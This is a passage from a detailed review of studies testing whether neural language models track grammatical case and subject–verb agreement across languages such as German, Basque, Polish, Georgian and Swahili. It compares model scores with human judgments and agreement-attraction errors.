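|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Accusative | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Dative | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| All | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

When the violation was a second nominative, the LSTM gave the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability 61 percent of the time, probably because nominatives are more frequent than the other cases. An automatic count of German Wikipedia found twice as many nominative phrases as accusative ones, and eight times as many accusative phrases as dative ones. Replacing a rarer form with a nominative raises the sentence's probability, and the LSTM did not track the clause's structure well enough to offset this. Syncretism probably strengthens the effect, because the other uses of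 *der* make it more common than the number of nominatives alone would suggest.

The same bias inflates the LSTM's score of 0.84 on doubled datives. The unigram model, which has no representation of grammar, also scores 0.84. The average over all three violations is a fairer measure because the frequency effects largely cancel out, and on that average the LSTM scores only 0.06 above the baselines.

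The bigram model is a rather weak baseline, though. In *der Soldat der Offizier*, it predicts the second *der* from *Soldat* alone. A 5-gram model would also use the first *der*, so the result doesn't show how well a model using slightly longer word sequences could do.

The order of the cases also mattered. These are averages over all assignments of nouns to roles, including the nonsensical ones:

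| Order of cases | Example | People | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative, accusative, dative | *der Soldat einen Brief dem Offizier* | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Nominative, dative, accusative | *der Soldat dem Offizier einen Brief* | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Dative, nominative, accusative | *dem Offizier der Soldat einen Brief* | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Accusative, nominative, dative | *einen Brief der Soldat dem Offizier* | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
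| Dative, accusative, nominative | *dem Offizier einen Brief der Soldat* | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Accusative, dative, nominative | *einen Brief dem Offizier der Soldat* | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

People did best when the subject came first and worst when it came last. This fits earlier findings, summarised in *Constraints on Argument Linearization in German* (Ellsiepen and Bader, 2018), that German speakers find a sentence less acceptable when its two objects are swapped and less acceptable still when an object comes before the subject. The LSTM fell below chance on the two orders that begin with an accusative. The bigram model also scored lowest on these orders (0.45 and 0.39), which suggests that the LSTM was responding partly to unusual word sequences rather than to the set of cases. BERT's scores varied much less, and it did well even on orders that must have been rare in its training data.

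### Inanimate datives

BERT scored lower when the sentence had an unusual meaning. It scored about 0.96 when the inanimate noun was the direct object, as a letter normally is, 0.83 when it was the subject, and only 0.67 when it was the recipient, as in *dass der Soldat den Offizier einem Brief schreibt* ("that the soldier writes the officer to a letter"). Rochereau and colleagues conclude that BERT has learned that datives should refer to people, a constraint they do not find in the human ratings.

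That is plausible, since recipients usually are people. But the human scores can't really rule out the same preference in people, because they were between 0.54 and 0.58 on all four kinds of nonsensical sentence, so close to chance that they could hardly drop further. Familiar phrases are another possible explanation. Changing *einem Brief* to *einen Brief* in the example above creates a double accusative, but it also restores the very common *einen Brief schreibt*. A model could prefer the ungrammatical version for that reason alone, without any general bias about datives.

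### Does BERT do better than people?

The AUC measures agreement with the researchers' labels, which treat all 36 versions of a template as equally acceptable, although German speakers do not. A model that reproduced the human ratings exactly would score 0.63, the same as people, so BERT's 0.82 doesn't show that it knows German grammar better than they do. With the letter as direct object, speakers' AUC was 0.99 in the most usual order (nominative, dative, accusative) and 0.65 in the least usual one, while BERT's was 0.99 and 0.95. The two were equally good on ordinary sentences, and BERT scored higher where speakers found the "correct" sentence almost as bad as the incorrect ones.

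BERT's scores correlated with the human results about as well as the LSTM's (0.73 and 0.71), but less well than DistilBERT's (0.81). Rochereau and colleagues suspect that BERT overgeneralises by applying the rule against doubled cases without regard to how people use the language.

The rating procedure probably also lowered the human score. Each person rated sentences one at a time and saw at most five from any template, so most comparisons were between ratings from different people. Random differences between raters push an AUC towards 0.5. Three quarters of the sentences were ungrammatical and many of the rest were absurd, so many ratings may have bunched at the bottom of the scale. Raters were told to ignore whether the situation was likely, but the results suggest that they could not. Marvin and Linzen showed their English participants both sentences in a pair and asked which was better.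 That method would likely give a higher human score here too.

BERT's scoring procedure also makes its task easier than the LSTM's. When BERT predicts *dem* in *dass der Soldat dem Offizier einen Brief schreibt*, its input already contains a nominative and an accusative, so only the dative is missing. At the same point, the LSTM's input stops at *der Soldat*. BERT was also trained on far more text. The gap between 0.57 and 0.82 therefore doesn't show that the transformer architecture itself is better at tracking case.

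### Order without distance

The three phrases are adjacent, so the first and last articles are only a few words apart. The test therefore shows whether a model can handle cases in any order, but provides little evidence about how well it tracks them over longer distances. It also requires less structure than it may seem to, because a model could record each case that appears after *dass* and flag any repeat.

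The checklist would fail on a sentence with a relative clause. In *dass der Soldat, den der Lehrer kennt, dem Offizier einen Brief schreibt* ("that the soldier whom the teacher knows writes the officer a letter"), the second nominative, *der Lehrer*, is correct because it belongs to a different clause. A model would need a separate list for each clause and would have to return to the first list after *kennt*. Webelhuth's experiment on depth and distance comes closer to testing this, since it also covers dative marking.

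### Using case to tell who did what

A model that rejects a double nominative may still not use case to work out who is writing to whom. Ordinary text is poorly suited to testing this, because meaning and word order usually make the answer clear without case. *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022) found that grammar often marks the subject more than once, or marks it when no other reading is possible. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) makes a similar criticism of earlier studies of models' internal states, whose natural sentences probably contained few hard cases. The fronted-object sentences of Zaczynska and colleagues had the same weakness.

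Reinig and Markert (2023), in *Can current NLI systems handle German word order?*, avoided it by using only people as subjects and objects. Their test, WOGLI, is a set of inference problems: a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. For the first sentence *Der Arzt warnt den Kunden* ("The doctor warns the client"), the two possible second sentences are:

- *Den Kunden warnt der Arzt.* The object is now in front, but the doctor still warns the client, so this follows.
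- *Der Kunde warnt den Arzt.* The client warns the doctor, so this does not follow.

The sentences contain the same nouns and the same verb, so a model can tell them apart only by case marking or, when one noun is plural, by verb agreement as well. Reinig and Markert left out combinations such as *Die Freundin begrüßt David*, which can mean either "The friend greets David" or "David greets the friend" because neither case marking nor agreement identifies the subject. They used 50 common verbs and 144 nouns to generate 16,971 first sentences and twice as many problems.

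They trained three models on 392,000 inference problems machine-translated from English, then tested them on WOGLI. GBERT-large is a larger German model than any discussed so far.

| Test | German BERT (base) | GBERT-large | Multilingual BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference problems | 76.7% | 84.7% | 75.2% |
| WOGLI, object first, follows | 100% | 87.9% | 100% |
| WOGLI, subject first, does not follow | 0.3% | 27.4% | 0.02% |
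| WOGLI, all | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.0% |

The two smaller models answered "follows" almost every time. They had apparently learned to accept any second sentence made of the same words as the first, which usually works on ordinary problems. The unusual word order doesn't explain their errors, because GBERT-large gave the object-first sentences much lower probabilities than the other models did, yet classified them correctly far more often.

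The training data offered little reason to learn anything better, because translation from English had removed most of the German examples in which case matters. Only 1.8 percent of its comparable German clauses put the object first, and most of these began with *das* ("this"), as in *Das werde ich tun* ("This I will do"). In text originally written in German, the figure is about 14 percent.

GBERT-large did make some use of case. On problems with reversed roles, it was right 33 percent of the time when the new subject was a masculine noun and 22 percent when it was feminine. Unlike feminine articles, masculine ones change between nominative and accusative. There was no such difference in accuracy between men's and women's names, which have no case marking.

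Accuracy was 37 percent when both nouns were singular and 24 percent when one was plural, even though verb agreement also identifies the subject in the second group. Agreement seemed not to help, but the groups also differ in case marking. All five singular patterns include a masculine singular noun, whose article shows its case, while only four of the twelve mixed patterns do. The lower score may come from having fewer of these articles, which would mean the model relied more on case than on agreement.

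### What extra training taught the model

Reinig and Markert then added some WOGLI problems to the training data and tested GBERT-large on the remaining problems and on four new sets. "102" and "1,037" are the numbers of first sentences added, each with both of its second sentences.

| Test | None added | 102 added | 1,037 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining WOGLI problems | 57.7% | 86.0% | 99.98% |
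| Pronoun as subject | 53.2% | 78.0% | 98.9% |
| Verbs with a dative object | 58.1% | 79.4% | 94.7% |
| Verbs with two objects | 73.9% | 92.6% | 99.6% |
| Object first, does not follow | 0.2% | 0.8% | 23.5% |

(The figure of 57.7 percent is for all WOGLI problems.)

Including a couple of hundred extra problems in a training set of 392,000 raised accuracy by 28 points. The model had probably already learned much of the relevant grammar from its original training on German text, since so few examples are unlikely to have taught it German case. The extra problems probably trained it to use that grammar for this task. A low score on an inference test is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned the grammar.

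The last row uses sentences such as *Den Arzt warnt der Kunde* ("The client warns the doctor"), which put the object first and also reverse the roles. The model had seen all the words and both word orders, but it got more than three quarters of these wrong. In the added training data, every object-first sentence followed from the first sentence and no subject-first sentence did. A model could thus score 100 percent on WOGLI by answering "follows" whenever the second sentence begins with its object, without comparing who does what in the two sentences.

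Even this shortcut requires some grammar, because only case or agreement shows that the first noun is an object. So the 99.98 percent is good evidence that GBERT-large can tell subjects from objects, but not that it understands what the difference means for the event. Adding the reversed object-first sentences to the training data would have removed the shortcut.

### Parsers on clear and ambiguous sentences

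A parser is a program that labels the grammatical relations in a sentence, so its output directly shows which noun it has labeled as the subject. *When Beards Start Shaving Men* (Fischer, de Kok and Hinrichs, 2020) tested six parsers on 18,502 German clauses with one subject and one object. The parsers were trained on newspaper sentences with the relations already marked, in which the subject came first 81 percent of the time.

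The test has one part (10,839 sentences) in which word forms mostly show which noun is the subject, and another (7,663 sentences) in which they never do. For example, *weil den Kunden das Ergebnis erstaunt* and *weil die Kundin das Ergebnis erstaunt* both mean "because the result surprises the customer". *Den Kunden* cannot be a subject, but *die Kundin* can, so the reader can tell only from the meaning that it isn't. The table gives the share of subjects and objects that the best parser, built on the multilingual transformer XLM-RoBERTa, labelled and attached correctly.

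| Word order | Forms mostly clear | Forms ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, verb, object | 99.0% | 93.4% |
| Object, verb, subject | 88.9% | 40.0% |
| Subject, object, verb (*weil* clause) | 98.6% | 95.8% |
| Object, subject, verb (*weil* clause) | 80.4% | 9.5% |

The parser nearly always took the first noun of a *weil* clause as the subject when the word forms were ambiguous, but usually did not when they were clear. The difference between 80.4 and 9.5 percent is strong evidence that it used word forms, since a parser that relied only on word order would fail on both sets. The size of the difference is approximate because the two sets don't contain exactly the same sentences.

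The parser was not relying on meaning either. Most of the sentences have a person as subject and a thing as object, but the parser still scored 96.8 percent on clear sentences in which both were people or animals. It scored 72.5 percent on ambiguous sentences of that kind.

These results look much better than those on WOGLI, probably because the parser was trained on thousands of examples in which the task was to find the subject. *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages* (2019) found something similar for recurrent networks trained directly on agreement. When every noun in an altered version of English carried an unambiguous case ending, the networks predicted the grammatical number of both subject and object with more than 98 percent accuracy, even with flexible word order. Neural networks can clearly use case when their training rewards it,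 but these results don't show what an ordinary language model does with case after learning only to predict words.

### More recent models

The largest models in these German tests are small by current standards. Reinig and Markert tested two bigger multilingual models, with 550 million and 1.2 billion parameters, which scored 55 and 52 percent on WOGLI. They also gave 102 WOGLI problems to ChatGPT in February 2023, but its answers varied with small changes in wording and between repetitions. That trial provides almost no evidence about newer chat models.

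Temesgen, Di Marco and Fraser (2025), in *Extracting Linguistic Information from Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B to label subjects, objects and indirect objects in ten languages, including German. Both models were good at subjects and worst at indirect objects, which were also the rarest in the data. Without examples of the task, their scores were mostly below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A first set of examples roughly doubled the scores, which suggests that much of the difficulty came from the required output format. Because the sentences came from treebanks, even a high score would not have shown that the models were using case.

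Another approach is to alter sentences and measure how much a model's accuracy changes. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026) had multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa fill in a hidden word in sentences whose words had all been replaced with their dictionary forms, shuffled, or both. Removing the inflections made the models considerably less accurate in German but made almost no difference in Chinese, which has very little inflection. Shuffling all the words brought accuracy close to zero in every language. Feldman and colleagues take this as a sign that inflection does not make up for lost word order.

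That conclusion is too strong for German. Shuffling individual words separates each noun from its article, and so from most of its case marking. A German speaker couldn't say who wrote to whom either, given *dem*, *einen*, *der*, *Brief*, *Soldat* and *Offizier* in random order. A fairer test would move whole phrases, as Rochereau and colleagues did.

*ROLECUE* (2026) tests this more directly, in models that take both pictures and text. In one task, the model sees only a sentence, in German or one of five other languages, and must say whether the person in red or the person in blue performs the action. In half of the sentences the person acted upon comes first, so a model that always picks the first noun gets those wrong. Either person could plausibly perform the action, so the meanings of the words don't reveal the answer. Each question appears with its two answers in both orders.

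## Results in other inflected languages

German verbs agree only with their subject, and German subjects are nominative. Other languages have agreement and case patterns that a German test can't cover. A Basque verb agrees with its subject, object and recipient. In Basque, Hindi and Georgian, the case of the subject depends on the kind of verb or on its tense. Swahili has 18 noun classes (counting singular and plural separately), compared with three genders in German. In Turkish, a plural subject can take a singular verb. The amount of text available for training also differs greatly between these languages, which has a large effect on the scores.

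### Basque verbs and their three arguments

In *Kutxazainek bezeroari liburuak eman dizkiote* ("The cashiers gave the books to the customer"), the last word shows that several people gave several things to one person. The endings of the nouns show case and number:

| Case | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutive | *-a* | *-ak* |
| Ergative | *-ak* | *-ek* |
| Dative | *-ari* | *-ei* |

In Basque, the ergative marks the subject of a verb that has an object. The absolutive marks the object, and also the subject of a verb without an object. "The cashiers" is therefore *kutxazainek* when they give something, but *kutxazainak* in "The cashiers are here". The ending *-ak* can be a plural absolutive or a singular ergative, so *Pertsonak zuhaitzak ikusten ditu* can mean either "The person sees the trees" or "The tree sees the people".

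Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018), in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, hid the part of the Basque verb that carries agreement and trained an LSTM to predict the number of each argument, or its absence. The network read about 936,000 Wikipedia sentences in both directions. It was trained directly on agreement, like the English network of 2016. The English network was right in more than 99 percent of ordinary sentences, while the Basque network was right 87.1 percent of the time for the ergative, 93.8 percent for the absolutive and 98.0 percent for the dative. The dative score is the least impressive of the three because only about 3.5 percent of the sentences contain a dative. A program that always answered "none" would score about 96.5 percent, and the network found only 55 percent of the datives.

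Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for causes of the errors. Using only sentences with a single verb raised ergative accuracy to 90.6 percent, leaving out sentences with the ambiguous *-ak* raised it to 90.9, and doing both raised it to 92.6. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because Basque speakers often omit the subject. When the verb marks a plural ergative, 55 percent of the sentences contain no word ending in *-ek*, so the network can only predict the number from context. The low ergative score is therefore weak evidence that the network failed to learn the grammar.

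Case marking helped very little. When Ravfogel and colleagues replaced each ending with a label that showed only its number, ergative accuracy fell by one point, to 86.0 percent. This is a reason to be cautious about crediting case marking for German LSTMs doing better than English ones.

A second task removed the endings from the nouns and had the network restore them, which avoided the problem of missing subjects. The F1 score, which combines the share of predicted endings that are right with the share of real endings the network finds, was 83.2 for *-ak* and 65.0 for the rare dative plural *-ei*. Hiding the verbs lowered these scores to 72.0 and 47.3, so the network was using the verb to choose the endings. It may have relied partly on whichever verb was closest. In a set of sentences with two verbs, it scored 84.1 on *-ak* when the noun belonged to the closest verb and 76.9 when it did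 not, though the distance to the noun's own verb also differed between the two groups.

Transformers later did better on some Basque sentences than on others. Kryvosheieva and Levy (2024), in *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, tested 18 multilingual models with between 178 million and 176 billion parameters on generated minimal pairs. In one pair, the correct sentence is *Saltzaileak tomateak prestatu zituen* ("The salesman prepared the tomatoes"), and the ungrammatical one ends in *zuen*, the form used with a singular object. The noun being tested always differs in number from the others, so a model can't succeed by matching the verb to the wrong noun.

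The models averaged 74.1 percent on Basque, and the best one, mGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, reached 92.6 percent. Eight of the 18 models were above chance on all eight Basque tests. Sentences with an indirect object were the hardest, and on each test of this kind at least one model did significantly worse than chance. Kryvosheieva and Levy point out that indirect objects are rare, with 1,021 in a Basque treebank compared with 8,595 subjects and 7,508 direct objects. The verb also uses a completely different set of forms when there is an indirect object, so a model can't infer them from simpler sentences. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training the same model on more sentences with indirect objects.

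### From treebanks to minimal pairs in 101 languages

Kryvosheieva and Levy had to put together a vocabulary of about 300 words and a set of sentence patterns for each language. That is impractical for a hundred languages, so Jumelet and colleagues automated the process for MultiBLiMP. Their program works in four steps:

1. It finds a verb and its subject in a treebank sentence.
2. It checks that the language requires the two to agree.
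3. It looks up the other forms of the verb and substitutes one that differs in number, person or gender.
4. It keeps at most 100 pairs for each condition (such as a plural subject before its verb), sampled so that short and long distances, helpful and misleading nouns, and different words are all represented.

The last step reduced 1.4 million pairs to 128,321.

Turkish is an example of why the program needs the second step. "The boys are walking" can be either *Oğlanlar yürüyorlar*, with a plural verb, or *Oğlanlar yürüyor*, with a singular one. A test that treated the singular as an error would penalise models for correct sentences.

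The program therefore counts how often the verb has the same feature as its subject. For plural subjects that come before the verb, it estimates

P(verb is plural | subject is plural, subject comes first)

from the annotated sentences. In a language that requires agreement, this should be close to 1. These are the estimates for Dutch and Turkish:

| Subject | Word order | Dutch verb matches | Turkish verb matches |
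|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | Subject first | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Plural | Verb first | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Singular | Subject first | 98.8% | 97.5% |
| Singular | Verb first | 99.2% | 98.2% |

The program then tests whether each rate is significantly below 90 percent and discards the condition if it is. It keeps all four conditions for Dutch. For Turkish, it keeps only those with singular subjects, where a plural verb really is an error.

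When there are too few sentences to decide, the program keeps the pairs but labels them uncertain. Of the 101 languages, 87 have at least one condition in which the test confirmed agreement, so every pair in the other 14 is uncertain. The lowest scores should therefore be interpreted cautiously. On the nine pairs for Tupinambá, an indigenous language of Brazil, none of the ten large models for which Jumelet and colleagues list results by language got more than one right. A model that knew nothing about the language should get about half right. The low scores may be due to chance, since there are so few items. The "wrong" forms may also be shorter or more common than the right ones, or some of them may not be wrong.

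The minimal pairs in MultiBLiMP cover agreement in number in 90 languages, in person in 87 and in gender in 34. A smaller set covers participles, as in French *la fille est tombée* ("the girl fell"), where *tombée* has a feminine ending to agree with *fille*. All the pairs test agreement with the subject, so none test case or agreement with objects. Indo-European languages are heavily overrepresented.

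### How much the training text matters

Jumelet and colleagues grouped the languages by how much text each has in Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. In this table, "low" means the 60 percent of languages with the least text, and "high" means the 10 percent with the most.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 81.1% | 93.9% | 97.8% | 90.2% |
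| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 78.3% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 90.2% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion, chat version | 73.1% | 92.3% | 94.4% | 85.8% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 74.4% | 84.6% | 92.5% | 82.7% |
| Goldfish, one model per language | 88.0% | 95.6% | 95.9% | 93.8% |

Llama and Gemma had the best overall average of the 42 models. They scored 99.0 and 98.8 percent in German, so results in German are weak evidence of how such models handle most of the world's languages.

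The Goldfish models are small, with at most 500 million parameters, and each learned a single language from no more than a gigabyte of text. They exist for only 70 of the 101 languages. On those 70, they averaged 93.8 percent, compared with 93.2 for Gemma and 92.6 for Llama. In 14 languages, the Goldfish model was significantly better than every other model. For Northern Sami, it scored 96.9 percent and the best large model 72.5. For Wolof, the scores were 97.0 and 86.1.

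The grammar of Northern Sami is unlikely to explain the large models' low scores, since a small model can learn it from a modest amount of text. The more likely cause is that the language makes up a tiny part of the large models' training data. The small models may also have seen more of the treebank sentences before, though this probably can't account for a gap of 24 points. In German, where the large models have plenty of text, the Goldfish model scored 98.0 percent, slightly lower than the large models.

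A larger model that covers more languages can do worse than a smaller one that covers fewer. Four of the five XGLM models that Kryvosheieva and Levy tested cover 30 languages, and their developers gave extra weight to languages with little text. The fifth, with 4.5 billion parameters, covers 134 languages without that extra weight. It scored lowest of the five on seven of the eight Basque tests, below even the smallest XGLM, which has an eighth as many parameters. Its developers changed both the number of languages and the weighting, so the comparison can't show which change lowered the scores.

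Larger models usually did better. Average accuracy rose from 86.9 percent for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters to 90.2 percent for the one with 70 billion, with significant gains in 48 languages and no significant losses. But no language gained more than ten points, so size alone did not close the gap between languages.

Chat training lowered accuracy by about three points on average, by 4.4 points for Gemma but only 0.9 for Llama. The test measures only the probabilities a model assigns to plain text, and chat training changes those probabilities, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the chat models are worse at grammar. Jumelet and colleagues tried putting the sentences into Gemma's chat format, but this did not improve accuracy.

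Models' knowledge about grammar follows the same pattern as their use of it. In *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about grammatical and other features of 2,660 languages, such as how each language marks the plural. GPT-4o did best, with 36.7 percent accuracy, but no model beat always giving the most common answer for each feature. Accuracy was higher for languages with a larger Wikipedia.

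### Distance and attractors across languages

MultiBLiMP also helps to separate two possible causes of difficulty, the number of words between subject and verb and the kind of words they are. Jumelet and colleagues measured each model's margin, which is the log probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one:

Δ = ln P(correct sentence) − ln P(incorrect sentence)

A margin of 0.69 means that the correct sentence is twice as probable as the incorrect one. For Llama 70B, Gemma 27B and the Goldfish models, they then used linear regression to estimate how each of several properties of a pair affects the margin when the others are held constant.

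The margin shrank when nouns between the subject and verb conflicted with the subject and grew when they matched it, but greater distance between subject and verb did not reduce it. The margin was also smaller when the correct form was split into more word pieces or the sentence was improbable. Agreement in person gave larger margins than agreement in number or gender, perhaps because the first and second person involve only a few very common pronouns, such as "I" and "you", whereas models have to learn number and gender for thousands of nouns.

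Kryvosheieva and Levy's Hindi and Swahili tests fit this pattern. In Hindi, the subject takes the particle *ne* if the verb has an object and is perfective (presents the action as completed). *Sā̃ṛ inkī gājar khātā hai* ("The bull eats their carrot") has no *ne*, so the perfective *khāyā hai* would be correct only if *ne* were added. Kryvosheieva and Levy lengthened the object from "carrot" to "their carrot" to "their friend's carrot", which moves the verb further from the place where *ne* would stand. Average accuracy over all the Hindi tests was 87.3 percent, and it did not fall as the object got longer.

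Multilingual BERT was the exception, scoring the habitual form higher than the perfective even after *ne*. Frequency doesn't seem to explain this, since perfective verbs are more common than habitual ones in a Hindi treebank (641 against 515).

In Swahili, a prefix on the verb or adjective shows the class of the subject:

- *Nyumba za wanasayansi hawa wazee ni nyekundu.* ("The houses of these old scientists are red.")
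- \**Nyumba za wanasayansi hawa wazee ni wekundu.* (The prefix *w-* matches the scientists.)

The 18 models averaged 50.4 percent, which is no better than guessing, and the best reached 60.1 percent. A few scored above 70 percent on the simplest test, where only "of" and one noun separate the subject from the verb. Adding the word for "these" before the verb lowered scores by about 14 points.

*Hawa* ("these") and *wazee* ("old") both agree with "scientists", so each one adds distance and also repeats the wrong class just before the model has to choose. The words added in Hindi don't compete in this way, because none of them is a second *ne*. This would explain why longer phrases lowered accuracy in Swahili but not in Hindi, although the comparison is loose because the models were so much weaker in Swahili to begin with.

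"Long-range" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what makes agreement difficult. A sentence with ten words between subject and verb, none of them a conflicting noun (an attractor), can be easier than a sentence with a single attractor, and a test without attractors may reveal little however long its sentences are. Distance may still matter. The regression provides little evidence about very long gaps because they are rare in treebanks. It also holds attractors constant, while in ordinary text a longer gap is more likely to contain one.

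### The genitive in Polish

Treebanks can also supply tests of case. Gallagher used a Polish one to make 900 pairs in which the genitive is correct, for three different reasons, and tested ten masked models. The table gives the averages over the ten models, with the original nouns and with implausible ones from other sentences:

| Reason for the genitive | Example | Items | Original nouns | Implausible nouns |
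|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition | *bez jedzenia* (without food) | 109 | 96% | 82% |
| Negated verb | *Nie zjadłem jabłka* (I didn't eat the apple) | 378 | 76% | 73% |
| Verb that governs the genitive | *Szukałem klucza* (I was looking for the key) | 413 | 75% | 65% |

The negated sentences are the most interesting because the verb alone does not determine the object's case. "I ate the apple" is *Zjadłem jabłko*, with the object in the accusative, and adding *nie* ("not") changes the object to the genitive *jabłka*. The best model, PolBERT, got 93 percent of these sentences right, and multilingual BERT got 66 percent.

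When the nouns were implausible, accuracy fell most after prepositions. Some of the original items contain set phrases, such as *od strony* ("from the direction of"), which a model could have memorised. Memorisation can help less with negation, where accuracy hardly changed.

The genitive is the right answer in all 900 items, so a model with a general bias towards the genitive would pass without using the negation. Pairing each negated sentence with its affirmative version, where the accusative is right, would rule this out. A bias towards the accusative may be more likely, since it is about ten times as common as the genitive on the objects of affirmative verbs in the treebank, but the test can't show which bias a model has.

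The larger version of a model was not always better. The smaller HerBERT scored 90 percent on negation and the larger one 57, although the larger one does better on a Polish benchmark of tasks that depend mostly on meaning. Gallagher suggests that the larger model may have scored lower on negation because it was trained on more than five times as much text, but of lower quality.

### The ergative in Georgian

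Georgian changes the case of both subject and object with the tense:

| Tense | Example | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | *Mama sakhls ashenebs* (Father builds a house) | nominative | dative |
| Past | *Mamam sakhli aashena* (Father built a house) | ergative | nominative |
| Perfect | *Mamas sakhli aushenebia* (Father has evidently built a house) | dative | nominative |

To choose between the Georgian forms *mama* (nominative), *mamam* (ergative) and *mamas* (dative), a model has to use the form of the verb, which often comes last. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (Gallagher and Heyer, 2026) introduces 370 items that offer all three forms, so guessing gives 33 percent accuracy. With the noun hidden, five masked language models chose the correct form on average 88.6 percent of the time for the nominative, 48.8 percent for the dative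 and 24.4 percent for the ergative. In most of the errors on dative and ergative items, the models chose the nominative. The German LSTM that accepted clauses with two nominatives had a similar bias.

Gallagher and Heyer link these scores to how common each case is. Their treebank has 11,438 nominatives, 10,034 datives and 475 ergatives. Frequency may well explain the trouble with the ergative, but not the 40-point gap between the nominative and the dative, which are almost equally common.

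Tokenisation is another possible cause, because the longer forms often contain the nominative, as "jogs" contains "jog". In Gallagher's earlier Georgian test, which used 1,213 two-way pairs and four masked models, 34 to 41 percent of the pairs had this overlap, depending on the tokeniser. Removing those pairs didn't change the overall pattern. The models chose the ergative over the nominative 22 to 61 percent of the time, but over the dative 51 to 83 percent.

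One left-to-right model in the 2026 study, a 1.3-billion-parameter version of mGPT with further training on Georgian, did far better. Scored on whole sentences, it got 84 percent of the ergatives right and at least 78 percent on every other test. A language model can therefore learn the Georgian ergative even though it is rare. Training on Georgian was not enough, since a smaller GPT-2 model for Georgian got only 16 percent of the ergatives right. Gallagher and Heyer caution that high scores may partly reflect sentences the model had already seen.

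The large models in MultiBLiMP scored between 87 and 98 percent on subject–verb agreement in Georgian. They are much bigger than the masked models that failed on the ergative, so the difference in results doesn't prove that case is harder than agreement. But a model's agreement score in a language doesn't indicate how well it handles case there.

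## Whether models err where human speakers err

Fluent English speakers sometimes say "the key to the cabinets are". A model that makes the same mistake may still have learned the agreement rule, so a low score on sentences where a plural noun separates a singular subject from its verb doesn't by itself show that the model fails to represent sentence structure. Researchers learn more by checking whether people and models make errors on the same sentences.

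### Agreement attraction in people

Psycholinguists call these errors agreement attraction, and most work on them goes back to experiments that Bock and Miller published in 1991. *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences* (Lasri, Seminck and colleagues, 2022) quotes one of their examples, "The readiness of our conventional forces are at an all-time low". The verb should agree with "readiness", but people often prefer the plural.

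In production experiments, participants complete a sentence that begins with a phrase like "the key to the cabinets", and the researcher counts the agreement errors. In comprehension experiments, participants judge complete sentences or read them word by word while a computer times each word. They read "were" faster in "The key to the cabinets were rusty" than in "The key to the cabinet were rusty", although both sentences contain the same error.

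*Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) reports that attraction appears reliably in reading only when the subject is singular and the verb is wrong. A singular distractor does little to hide the error in "The keys to the cabinet was rusty", and a plural one barely slows readers at the correct "was" in "The key to the cabinets was rusty". A model that always agreed with the nearest noun would not show this asymmetry, because it would err just as often with plural subjects as with singular ones.

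The leading explanation is cue-based retrieval, which Turk and Neu (2026) describe in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*. Readers store each noun with its features and expect a verb that fits the subject. If they meet "were" after a singular subject, they search their memory for a noun that is plural, nominative and in subject position. "Key" is nominative and in subject position. "Cabinets" also matches two features, because it is plural and its form could be nominative, so readers occasionally retrieve it by mistake and the sentence seems fine to them. "Cabinet" matches only one and rarely interferes.

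### Distractors that look like subjects

If this explanation is right, a distractor should mislead people less when its case marking shows that it can't be a subject. Hartsuiker and colleagues tested this in German in 2003. Their participants completed sentences that began with phrases like these:

- *Die Stellungnahme gegen die Demonstrationen ...* ("The statement against the demonstrations ...")
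- *Die Stellungnahme zu den Demonstrationen ...* ("The statement on the demonstrations ...")

Both subjects are singular and need *war* ("was"). *Gegen* governs the accusative and *zu* the dative. In the plural, the accusative article *die* is also the nominative one, while *den* can only be dative. Counting the features that a reader would look for after the wrong verb *waren* ("were") gives this:

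| Noun phrase | Plural | Could be nominative | In subject position | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *die Stellungnahme* | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| *die Demonstrationen* | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| *den Demonstrationen* | yes | no | no | 1 |

As predicted, participants produced significantly more wrong plural verbs after *die Demonstrationen* than after *den Demonstrationen*.

The two phrases also contain different prepositions, which is a weakness because attraction is stronger between nouns that are closely connected in meaning. Slioussar's 2018 experiments on Russian largely avoid this problem. In Russian, the genitive singular of many nouns looks the same as the nominative plural. Slioussar, Magomedova and Makarova (2022) summarise the results in *The Role of Case Syncretism in Agreement Attraction*:

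| Subject phrase | Form of the distractor | Same form as the nominative plural? | Attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ssylka na dokumenty* (reference to documents) | accusative plural | yes | strongest |
| *material dlja stat'i* (material for an article) | genitive singular | yes | weaker |
| *material dlja statej* (material for articles) | genitive plural | no | none detected |

The last two phrases have the same nouns and the same preposition, so only the form of the singular *stat'i* can explain why it led to more plural verbs than the plural *statej*. The effect appeared both when people produced sentences and when they read them.

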